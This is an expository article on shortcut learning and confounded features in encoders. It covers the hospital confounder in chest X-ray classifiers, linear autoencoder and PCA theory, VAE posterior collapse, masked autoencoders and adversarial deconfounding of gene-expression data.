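# Shortcut learning and confounded features in learned representations

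## Encoders, confounders and shortcuts

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to base predictions on features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. It affects both classifiers and encoders, which are learned functions that turn an input such as an image into a shorter list of numbers that other models use. Many encoders learn from unlabelled data, so their training doesn't indicate which parts of the input will matter to later users. If the hospital that took an X-ray leaves a trace in the image, the encoder may store that trace along with the anatomy. A prediction model that relies on the trace then makes errors wherever the link between hospital and disease is different.

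The standard case comes from radiology. In the late 2010s, several groups were building neural networks to read chest X-rays, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether such networks worked at hospitals other than those that supplied the training images. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), they gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained their network on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They held out a fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals for testing and used the Indiana images only as an external test.

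Each network was scored by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on NIH images scored 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai's; the one trained on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on the NIH's. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. When Zech and colleagues split the pooled test set by hospital, this network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's, about the same as the single-hospital networks had scored on their own hospitals' images.

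So the gain existed only in comparisons between hospitals. Based on the prevalences, roughly three-quarters of the sick–healthy pairs in the pooled test set consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it, and a model can order all of these correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861.

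A network trained only to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians lay on the patient to mark left and right. Many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 image regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular retelling, goes well beyond these measurements when it says the pneumonia classifier looked only at the tokens. The classifier had also learned something about pneumonia, since otherwise its scores within a single hospital would have been near 0.5.

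To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The cohorts had the same overall prevalence and differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
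| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the training hospitals. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on X-rays from the training hospitals, but its Indiana score did not improve. It is less certain that the Indiana score fell, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals in the last column overlap.

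The 2018 network is now outdated, but chest radiographs still carry traces of their source. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four large public collections and found substantially worse performance whenever they tested on a collection the network had not seen. A classifier they trained to identify an image's source collection was right almost every time. The 2018 study is an imperfect guide to encoders because its network learned from pneumonia labels. The finding that applies most directly to encoders, a minor one in the paper, is that the hospital accounted for more of the variation than pneumonia did along the main directions of variation in the network's internal features.

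### Encoders and what people build on them

An encoder e takes an input x and returns z = e(x), a list of numbers called the latent representation, or latent. The latent is usually much shorter than the input. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 values, and its latent might have several hundred. Encoders are attractive because they can be reused. A clinic with a few hundred labelled scans has too few to train a large network, but it can pass them through an encoder that has already been trained, then use the latents and labels to train a second model, called a downstream model. This is often a linear model with one weight per entry of the latent.

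Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that every downstream model built on a flawed encoder can inherit its flaw, whereas a flawed classifier fails at only one task. Ordinary test scores may look fine until conditions change.

One way to train an encoder without labels is reconstruction training, which produces an autoencoder. An autoencoder pairs the encoder e with a decoder d, a second learned function that maps the latent back to the input's size. Training adjusts both functions to make the output resemble the input, typically by minimising the average of ‖x − d(e(x))‖² over the training set. If the latent were as long as the input, the pair could copy everything, but a short latent can keep only some of the information. Squared error favours keeping whatever varies most across the training set, and outcome labels have no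 influence on what is kept.

Joint-embedding training needs no decoder. It makes two altered copies of a photograph, such as two different crops, and trains the encoder to give both copies similar latents. The encoder could do this uselessly by giving every photograph the same latent, so each method also encourages variety. SimCLR pushes the latents of different photographs apart, while Barlow Twins penalises entries of the latent that duplicate one another. CLIP uses an image and a text in place of the two copies. In all these methods, the designer's choice of views (the paired inputs) helps determine what the encoder learns, much as labels do in supervised training. Kauffmann and colleagues found that SimCLR and Barlow Twins encoders responded to the people in photographs of fish and hardly at all to the fish. They attribute this to the cropping, because a person in the middle of the picture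 is enough to match one crop with another.

To find out what a latent contains, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a given piece of information from it, such as the hospital, the patient's sex or a diagnosis. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 linear probes at successive depths of a frozen X-ray encoder, whose own weights no longer change, and trained them to detect disease. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the final probe reached an AUC of 0.840 on images that showed a chest drain and 0.812 on images without one. Chest drains are part of the treatment, so a visible drain reveals the diagnosis. The probes' confidence rose only in the later layers, where earlier experiments had located shortcuts confined to a small patch of the image, and Pedersen and colleagues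 interpreted this as a sign of reliance on drains. This evidence is weak, because three of the five images labelled "no drain" that they examined closely did show a drain.

More generally, a successful probe shows that a simple model can extract the information from the latent, but it does not show that another downstream model uses that information.

### Signal, confounder, noise and selection

Four variables describe the problem. X is the input and Y is the outcome to predict. S is the signal the model is meant to learn, the part of the input whose relation to the outcome stays the same from place to place. C is the confounder. In a causal graph, where an arrow means "affects", S and C each have arrows to both X and Y, and there is no arrow between S and C.

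In the pneumonia study, S is the look of a diseased lung and C is the hospital. The arrow from C to X represents differences in scanners, image processing and metal tokens. The arrow from C to Y has two explanations. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas every Indiana patient was an outpatient, so the hospital is partly a proxy for how ill its patients were. The hospital also helped determine the recorded outcome, because Mount Sinai's labels came from a program that read the radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist had raised it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources applied.

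This use of "confounder" follows the causal literature. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) defines a confounder as a variable that causes two or more others and may thereby create a spurious correlation between them, meaning a statistical link that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), on bias in medical imaging, gives the example of age, which makes both deafness and bladder cancer more likely, so an analysis that ignores age could wrongly suggest that the two conditions are related. Causal graphs differ between papers. In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020), the confounder is unobserved and affects the image through the background, which then correlates with the label without causing it. Much of the machine-learning literature uses the term more loosely and calls the misleading feature itself a confounder.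 The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) advises against this, which is sensible because the feature in the image and the cause behind it call for different remedies.

A confounder affects both X and Y, while noise affects only X. Random grain in an X-ray makes the lung harder to see, and an encoder may waste capacity on it, but a downstream model with enough data gains nothing by giving it weight. The same physical trace can be noise in one dataset and a confounder in another. The usual example is batch effects, the systematic variation that comes from where, when or with what equipment people collected the data. In the cohort with 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the images still carried every token and scanner signature, but the network did as well on images from Indiana as on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data.

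Batch effects also arise inside a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a model used only at this hospital could rely on the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

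A correlation can also come from the way a dataset was put together. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) uses the example of a collection of cow and camel pictures. Both the animal and the colour of the landscape influence whether a picture is included, and this selection links the two, with a strength that depends on who collected the pictures. The causal arrows point from animal and landscape to selection, whereas in confounding they point outwards from a common cause. Zech and colleagues created this kind of selection deliberately in their five cohorts, setting the link between hospital and pneumonia by choosing which patients to include. Selection and confounding can look identical in the training set, but a link due to selection can vanish when someone collects the data differently, while a link due to a confounder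 lasts as long as the mechanism behind it.

### When reliance on the confounder does no harm

Using C improves a model's predictions on data like its training data. Among all predictions of Y from X, the conditional average E[Y | X] has the smallest expected squared error, and if X reveals C and C affects Y, that average depends on C. If the relation between X and Y is the same in use as in training, E[Y | X] remains the best predictor, and ignoring C would make the predictions worse. Relying on C becomes harmful under distribution shift, a change between training and use in the relations among inputs, confounders and outcomes.

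A shortcut that doesn't reduce accuracy can still make a model less useful. Zech and colleagues give the example of a pneumothorax detector that has learned to spot chest tubes. Doctors everywhere treat the condition with chest tubes, so the detector might generalise well across hospitals. But it would be of little use in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis have no tube yet. Similarly, ranking patients by hospital scores 0.861 on the pooled data but is useless to a doctor whose patients are all in the same hospital.

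### Shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) did much to popularize the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training data and works on fresh data from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set. The fresh data provide an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test, and the systematically different data provide an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test. Fewer rules pass both tests, and the intended solution is one of them.

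Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example of a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but drops to random guessing when the shapes move, because it has learned their positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well, since the network could judge by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, which is lower for the smaller moons. Nothing in the data favours shape, the rule a person would have chosen. The result also depends on the type of network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

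As they admit, people can differ on which solution counts as intended, so the definition depends on human judgement. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The water behind a bird is a spurious feature if the goal is to classify the bird, but if the goal is to classify the habitat, the water is relevant and the plumage is spurious. Someone therefore has to specify what the model is for, because inspecting the data alone cannot show which correlations are spurious.

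An older name for the phenomenon comes from Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and in 1904 a commission of thirteen found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and reported the results in *Clever Hans*. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He had been reading small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps approached the right number. The commission missed this because von Osten was not cheating and the horse's answers were correct.

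Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the name "Clever Hans" to image classifiers. They compared two systems that both recognised horses very well in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and scored how much each pixel contributed to a decision. For the deep neural network, the important pixels were on the horse and rider. For the older type of classifier, they were on a source tag in the bottom left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the older classifier's decision considerably, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse. The collection had been in use for years before anyone noticed the tags.

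### A numerical example

The X-ray and horse cases have too many moving parts for exact calculation. A much smaller model keeps the structure of the causal graph. Let S and C be independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X = (S, 3C)

Y = S + gC, with g = 0.8 in training and g = 0 in use.

The input is a pair of numbers, one for the wanted signal and one for the confounder. The factor 3 makes the confounder's trace stronger than the signal's, as the hospital's trace was in Zech and colleagues' network. The coefficient g is the strength of the arrow from C to Y. Setting it to 0 removes that arrow, so C is only noise when the model is used. In real data, the signal and confounder share the same pixels instead of each having its own coordinate, and outcomes are partly random.

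Since g does not appear in X, the inputs have the same distribution in training and in use. An encoder that learns only from inputs would therefore be the same in either setting, and comparing the new inputs with the old ones could not reveal the change. Detecting it requires outcomes from the new setting.

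## Why minimising reconstruction error stores the confounder

A scanner that alters every pixel affects an autoencoder's reconstruction error much more than a small sign of disease does. For linear networks, we can derive exactly what the encoder keeps with a short calculation.

### Linear autoencoders and principal components

Let the encoder be a matrix A and the decoder a matrix B, and shift the inputs so that their mean is zero. Training minimises

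L(A, B) = E‖x − BAx‖²

where E is the average over the training set. Take a latent of one number first. Pick a direction w of length 1, encode x as z = wᵀx, and decode z as zw. The reconstruction is the projection of x onto the line along w, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

E‖x − zw‖² = E‖x‖² − E[z²]

The term E‖x‖² is the total variance of the input, which does not depend on w, and E[z²] is the variance along w. The error is therefore smallest when w points in the direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds this direction, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on.

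The same holds for longer latents. The Eckart–Young theorem of 1936 implies that the best linear autoencoder with a latent of k numbers projects the input onto the space spanned by the first k principal components. Its error is the variance in all the other directions. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) traces the result for autoencoders to Baldi and Hornik, who also found no inferior local minima in which training could get stuck.

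Training determines this space but not the individual entries of the latent, because replacing the encoder A with GA and the decoder B with BG⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the reconstructions unchanged (Kunin, *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, 2019). A latent that contains the confounder may therefore have it mixed into every entry.

In the numerical example, the input is X = (S, 3C), whose coordinates have variances 1 and 9, so the confounder's coordinate accounts for 90% of the total variance. If w makes an angle θ with the S axis, the error of a one-number latent is 9 − 8 sin²θ. Keeping S alone gives an error of 9, while keeping 3C alone gives the lowest possible error, 1. The encoder therefore keeps 3C, and would do so even if C were unrelated to Y. Since S and C are independent, a latent equal to 3C contains no information about S, and no downstream model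 can recover S from it.

A latent with two numbers reduces the error to zero and keeps both variables. The numbers could equally well be S and 3C or S + 3C and S − 3C.

A confounder can have high variance and still be hard to see, because variance adds up over pixels. Suppose a scanner setting makes every pixel of a 224 by 224 image slightly brighter or darker, with a standard deviation of one grey level. The variance along that direction is 50,176, one unit for each pixel. A shadow on the lung that covers 400 pixels, with a standard deviation of ten grey levels, has a variance of only 40,000. A linear autoencoder that can store only one of the two would store the brightness change, which a radiologist would hardly notice.

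### When reconstruction and prediction agree

Reconstruction does no harm when the features that vary most are also relevant to the outcome. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, worked out when this happens. They studied image classification in general and did not single out confounders, but their method applies to any outcome.

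They start with a single linear encoder that serves two purposes. Put the training inputs in the columns of a matrix X and the outcomes in the columns of Y. With a linear predictor W added to the encoder A and decoder B, the combined loss is

L = ‖WAX − Y‖² + λ‖BAX − X‖²

The first term is the prediction error and the second is the reconstruction error, both computed from the same latent AX. At λ = 0 the solution is ordinary least-squares regression, provided the latent has enough dimensions, and it approaches PCA as λ grows. The two tasks agree if the best encoder is the same for every λ.

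Their condition for agreement uses two tables of similarities between training examples. XᵀX compares every pair of examples by their inputs, and YᵀY compares them by their outcomes. The tasks agree exactly when the top k eigenvectors of the two tables span the same space. In plainer terms, the k main ways in which the inputs differ must also be the k main ways in which the outcomes differ. Balestriero and LeCun found that real image datasets never met this condition, so they also defined a measure of partial agreement:

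alignment(k) = ‖YᵀYPₖ‖² / ‖YᵀYP‖²

Here the columns of P are the eigenvectors of XᵀX in order of decreasing eigenvalue, and Pₖ contains the first k of them. The measure rises from 0 to 1 as the latent gets longer. For a single outcome, it is the share of the outcome's predictable variance that a linear model can still predict from a latent of k numbers.

A shortcut can raise alignment computed from training labels, so a good score does not show that the latent contains S. In the numerical example, Y = S + 0.8C has variance 1.64 in training, of which C accounts for 0.64, so alignment(1) is 0.39. All of that comes from the confounder, and the same encoder would score 0 with g = 0.

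Balestriero and LeCun measured alignment on seven image datasets. It was close for pictures without backgrounds, even when the latent was only a fifth as long as the input. It was worse for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar pictures but ten classes instead of 100. For TinyImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, alignment rose only in proportion to the latent's length and was complete only when the latent was as long as the input. Backgrounds fill much of a photograph and vary a lot, so they take up the leading components.

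The best-known experiment in the paper filters the images before any classifier sees them. Balestriero and LeCun projected TinyImageNet onto its leading principal components, keeping 90% of the pixel variance, and trained a small convolutional network on the result. It classified 45% of test images correctly. They then kept the weakest components instead, with only 20% of the variance, and a network trained on those images reached 55%. (The two sets of components overlap, since the percentages add up to more than 100.)

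Autoencoders also learn the strong components first. Balestriero and LeCun tracked the reconstruction error of deep autoencoders along each component and found that it disappeared early in the strong directions and much later in the weak ones. In a linear autoencoder that starts from small weights, each direction at first grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its variance. In the numerical example, the confounder's direction grows at nine times the rate of the signal's. An encoder with a two-number latent will eventually store both, but if training stops early, it may store C and very little of S.

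This problem is hard to detect from reconstruction error. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. The two in each pair were identical except that one had an additional classification loss on its latent. At the same reconstruction error, on both training and test images, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The information that separates the classes accounts for so little of the pixel variance that including it barely affects the error. In *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026) found that an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error could keep falling during training while linear probes on its latents got worse.

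### How much the weak directions matter

The TinyImageNet result suggests that the useful information lies mostly in the weak directions. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, accept the numbers but reject that interpretation because of how Balestriero and LeCun divided the components. If the groups are defined by their share of the variance, the weak group needs an enormous number of components to reach even a modest share. By Ramesh and colleagues' count, the first five components of CIFAR-10 carry 90% of the variance and the other 3,067 carry the remaining 10%. Dividing the components this way therefore compares a few strong directions with thousands of weak ones.

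Ramesh and colleagues instead compared groups with equal numbers of components. The strongest group was usually the most useful, but the others were still surprisingly good. The weakest group of CIFAR-10 components gave 20% accuracy, twice chance. For ImageNet they used spatial frequencies instead of principal components, and a network trained on a band of high frequencies, in which people could not recognise anything, reached 65% accuracy. Even randomly chosen directions worked. They conclude that the information needed for these tasks is present many times over.

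Their comparison is the fairer one for judging what a short latent keeps, because a latent has a limited number of entries but no limit on variance. An encoder that can store 50 directions will often do well to store the 50 strongest. Because of the redundancy, a latent without the weak directions also still contains some of the wanted signal, at least for everyday photographs. A faint abnormality confined to one spot may not be repeated elsewhere in the image.

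None of this makes the confounder less likely to be in the latent. Confounders can be redundant too. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of a chest X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Classifiers can also favour strong directions, as autoencoders do. When Ramesh and colleagues trained classifiers on unfiltered ImageNet images and then removed the low frequencies from the test images, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of guessing, because the classifiers had not learned to use the useful information in the high frequencies.

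### Variational autoencoders drop the weakest directions

The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a mean and a spread for each entry of the latent, and the decoder receives a random draw from the resulting distribution. The loss is the squared reconstruction error divided by 2σ², where σ² is the noise variance the decoder assumes in the data, plus a penalty with weight β. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far each entry's distribution is from a standard normal distribution. The penalty is zero for an entry that ignores the input, so storing information increases it. If an entry's information improves the reconstruction too little, the entry ends up as pure noise, which researchers call posterior collapse.

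The linear case can again be solved exactly. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, proved that the best linear VAE is equivalent to probabilistic PCA, which models the data as a few underlying factors plus noise with the same variance, σ², in every direction. With σ² fixed, the best model does not encode directions whose variance is below σ². Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, included the penalty weight β and found that a direction is encoded only if its variance exceeds βσ².

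For the numerical example, with a latent of two numbers, this gives:

| Value of βσ² | What the latent keeps |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | S and C |
| Between 1 and 9 | C only |
| Above 9 | Nothing |

An ordinary linear autoencoder loses the signal S only if its latent has too few entries, but a VAE with β in the middle range loses S even though its latent has an entry free to hold it. The common practice of raising β to get a simpler latent removes the signal before the confounder.

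Experiments with nonlinear VAEs roughly match the linear theory. Lucas and colleagues trained networks with 200 latent entries on handwritten digits and counted an entry as collapsed if its penalty was nearly zero for at least 99% of images. About 90% of the entries collapsed with σ² fixed at 10, 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and none at 0.01. The pattern was less regular on photographs of faces, where 3% collapsed at σ² = 1 and 33% at 0.1. These counts don't show which image features were lost, so they don't test the linear theory's prediction that the weakest features are lost first.

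Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended one end of the table to nonlinear networks in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. They derived a criterion under which the whole latent collapses once σ² exceeds the variance of the strongest principal component, whatever the architecture. In a test on simulated data whose strongest component had variance 1, the penalty fell to zero when σ² reached 1. They report that the criterion also held on two real image datasets.

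Researchers disagree about how to prevent collapse. Lucas and colleagues recommended learning σ² along with the weights, since a linear model can then escape from the collapsed solutions. In their nonlinear experiments on digits, however, between 23% and 74% of the entries still collapsed, depending on the starting value of σ². Wang and Ziyin showed that collapse can occur or not occur whether or not the model learns σ², and attributed it to the part of the penalty that pulls the means towards zero. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) describes a self-reinforcing process in which the penalty pushes entries towards collapse if they vary little between inputs, and leaves the others active. Demisse's correction reduces the random noise that reaches the decoder but does not change the penalty. On black-and-white digits, it cut the number of collapsed entries from 16 to 1. With more active entries, the latent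 is more likely to encode S, but the method does not favour S over C.

### What masking changes

A masked autoencoder sees only part of the input and has to predict the rest. For images, training usually hides a large share of the square patches. This changes which features are worth keeping, as Medina Moreira and colleagues showed for a linear autoencoder with a one-number latent. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the input, r the direction the latent stores, and ρ the fraction of coordinates hidden. The part of the loss that favours one direction over another, which they call the reward, is

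Ordinary: rᵀΣr

Masked: ρ(1 − ρ) rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r

The ordinary reward is the variance along r. The masked reward depends only on correlations between coordinates. It omits the diagonal of Σ, which contains each coordinate's own variance, because a hidden coordinate cannot help to predict itself. The masked loss also penalises noisy inputs, which pushes the encoder further towards clean coordinates.

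Medina Moreira and colleagues compared PCA with a masked autoencoder on data with one factor common to all coordinates and independent noise of different strength in each. They proved that, under suitable conditions on the noise, PCA fails to find the common factor at any fixed ratio of samples to coordinates, however large. The masked autoencoder finds it once that ratio is large enough. In their model the common factor determines the outcome, so the masked autoencoder recovers the feature needed for downstream prediction.

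A confounder can be a common factor too. The numerical example shows the difference if some of the variables appear in more than one coordinate:

| Input | Ordinary one-number latent | Masked one-number latent |
|---|---|---|
| (S, 3C) | C | Neither, as no coordinate predicts another |
| (S, S, 3C) | C | S |
| (S, S, 3C, 3C) | C | C |

In the second row, masking recovers the signal because the confounder affects a single coordinate and nothing else in the input predicts it. In the third row, each copy of the confounder predicts the other, so the model stores the confounder again despite the masking. A speck of dirt on one detector is like the second row, while a scanner that changes the brightness or contrast of the whole picture is like the third, because any visible patch shows how the hidden ones should look. The hospital traces in chest X-rays are probably also like the third row, since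 most image regions contained them.

Bisulco and colleagues reached a compatible result for linear autoencoders trained with whole patches hidden. Their encoders favoured features shared by several patches. In simulated data with strong correlations between neighbours, the encoder gave most weight to patch edges, which best predict the adjacent patches. On street scenes, with 80% of the patches hidden and a low-dimensional latent, masked autoencoders also gave better depth estimates than an ordinary autoencoder.

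Adding Gaussian noise to the input, an older way of making reconstruction harder, has no comparable effect. Balestriero and LeCun proved that it does not change which directions a linear autoencoder chooses. If the noise has the same variance s in every direction, the encoder ranks a direction with variance v by v²/(v + s), which increases with v for any s. In the example with s = 1, the confounder scores 8.1 and the signal 0.5. Bisulco and colleagues describe adding noise as equivalent to a penalty on large weights in linear networks.

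Masking helps in practice, but not on every dataset. Balestriero and LeCun cite a rise in ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74% when masked autoencoders replace unmasked ones. In their calculations, masking improved alignment for CIFAR-100. For a set of handwritten Arabic digits, where alignment was already good, masking reduced it unless the masks hid single pixels. The best patch size differed between datasets, and choosing it requires knowing the task. How often the masks change also matters. According to Medina Moreira and colleagues, when the common factor is weak and half of the input is hidden, an autoencoder that reuses one mask per example needs about twice as many examples to detect the factor as one that draws a new mask each time. The calculation would be the same if the factor were a confounder.

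*From Pixels to Components* (2025) modifies the masked autoencoder to hide principal components instead of patches. Linear probes on its latents were more accurate after 200 passes through the training data than probes on an ordinary masked autoencoder after 800. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so a linear network could not predict the hidden ones from the visible ones. The improvement must come from nonlinear relations between components.

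### Where the argument stops

The argument holds only when the confounder has more variance than the signal, which is not always the case. If the second coordinate of the example were C/2 instead of 3C, its variance would be 0.25, and a one-number latent would keep S and drop the confounder. A thin text label could be dropped for the same reason, because it covers few pixels. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before training would give S and C equal variance, and reconstruction would no longer favour either. In real images, S and C share pixels, so no rescaling this simple separates them.

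The theory also predicts less when the latent vector is long. Current encoders often have hundreds of latent entries, and Balestriero and LeCun note that an autoencoder with enough capacity can store directions of both high and low pixel variance. For such encoders, the theory predicts that the confounder is present, but not that the signal is missing. Whether a downstream model relies on the confounder depends on how that model is trained. Joint-embedding training avoids the bias toward high pixel variance but has other biases.

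The linear theory also applies only partly to nonlinear networks. In the numerical example, a nonlinear decoder could bend a single line back and forth until it passed close to most points of the plane, and the position along that line would then carry some information about both S and C. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, with a sufficiently flexible encoder, their linear analysis is accurate at the start of training for any decoder, and throughout training if the decoder is linear. A nonlinear decoder can depart from the analysis later in training.

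Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) studied one such departure in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*. Their data contain two hidden factors. The first adds variance in one direction, so PCA can find it. The second adds no variance and is uncorrelated with the first, but still depends on it. For instance, it might tend to be high whenever the first is far from zero in either direction. A linear autoencoder cannot detect the second factor, but a nonlinear one with a single hidden unit can find both if its activation function (the fixed curve applied to the unit's input) suits the form of the dependence. In this example, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, can work, while the S-shaped tanh fails. The nonlinear autoencoder had higher reconstruction error on new data than the linear one, so choosing the model with the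 lower error would have meant choosing the one that missed the second factor.

This exception to the linear theory applies only if the two factors depend on each other. Conde Mendes and colleagues argue that if they are independent, even an algorithm designed for the problem fails to find the second factor when the number of samples grows only in proportion to the size of the input. In the causal graph used here, the wanted signal and the confounder are independent, so a strong confounder would not help a nonlinear autoencoder find a signal too weak for PCA to detect.

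## What autoencoders trained on confounded data have learned

Gene expression data record how active each gene is in a tissue sample. Laboratory differences can shift thousands of these measurements at once, so an autoencoder that favours high variance should encode those differences. *Adversarial deconfounding autoencoder for learning robust gene expression embeddings* (Dincer, Janizek and Lee, 2020) looked for this effect in breast cancer data, then tested whether latents without the laboratory differences worked better on samples from other sources.

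One study trained an autoencoder on the two largest datasets in a public collection of breast cancer studies. The first two principal components of the raw data clearly separated the samples by dataset. The difference between datasets was also the strongest source of variation in the autoencoder's latent. Of the latent's entries, 78% correlated significantly with the dataset label (p < 0.01), compared with about 1% expected by chance. The confounder was spread across so many entries that deleting one would not remove it. This fits the linear theory, in which training doesn't determine the individual entries.

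The 78% measures how many entries were related to the dataset label, but not how strongly. The two datasets contain at least 456 samples in total, enough for a correlation of about 0.12 to be significant at this level. An entry with that correlation shares only 1.5% of its variance with the label. The plots are better evidence that the effect was large, since the first two components show only the strongest variation.

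Dincer and colleagues then encoded samples from a third dataset that the autoencoder had not been trained on. These samples formed a separate group, far from both training datasets. Any downstream model fitted to the first two datasets would have had to extrapolate to make predictions for them.

### Predicting receptor status and tumour grade

The main experiment used five datasets with 1,139 samples and 13,018 genes. Dincer and colleagues condensed the genes into 1,000 cluster averages and trained encoders with 100 latent entries. The confounder was the dataset each sample came from. The two outcomes were whether the cancer cells had oestrogen receptors, which matters for choosing a treatment, and the tumour's grade from 1 to 3.

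The AD-AE paper compares an ordinary autoencoder with its own version, AD-AE, which penalises the encoder when a second network can predict from the latent which dataset a sample came from. It also tests three ways of correcting the expression values before training an ordinary autoencoder. One subtracts each dataset's average, and another also gives every gene the same spread in each dataset. The third is ComBat, a widely used method that makes similar adjustments but pools information across genes to make its estimates more stable.

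Each encoder was trained on four datasets, and the fifth served as an external test. A downstream linear model was trained on 80% of the labelled samples in those four datasets and tested internally on the other 20%. AD-AE predicted receptor status only slightly better than the other methods on the internal test, but clearly better on the external one. For grade, it did slightly worse than the others on the internal test but was again the best on the external one.

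Dincer and colleagues retrained every encoder ten times, so the result is unlikely to be due to a lucky training run. But the repeats all used the same external dataset, so they show that the result is stable for that dataset and provide little evidence of how AD-AE would perform on new ones.

The paper also relies on maps made with UMAP, which plots latents in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring samples together. In the ordinary autoencoder's map, the fifth dataset lay apart from the rest. Receptor-positive samples were mostly on the right in the training datasets and mostly on the left in the fifth. In AD-AE's map, the datasets overlapped and the positive samples were on the same side. UMAP does not preserve directions, so the switch from right to left doesn't prove that a linear model would predict receptor status backwards in the fifth dataset. The prediction scores are stronger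 evidence and support the same conclusion.

### Why the improvement appeared only on external data

Dincer and colleagues did not expect removing the confounder to help much on the internal test, because its samples came from the same datasets as the training samples. Removing it can even hurt performance on that test, because if one dataset contains more high-grade tumours than another, knowing the dataset helps to predict grade.

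In the numerical example, Y = S + 0.8C in training, but C no longer affects Y in use. A linear model with access to S and C predicts Y perfectly in training but has a mean squared error of 0.64 in use. A model with access only to S has an error of 0.64 in training and zero in use.

There is a general limit on how well a deconfounded feature can do on internal data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AI-based association analysis for medical imaging using latent-space geometric confounder correction*, give it as

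|corr(z, Y)| ≤ √(1 − r²)

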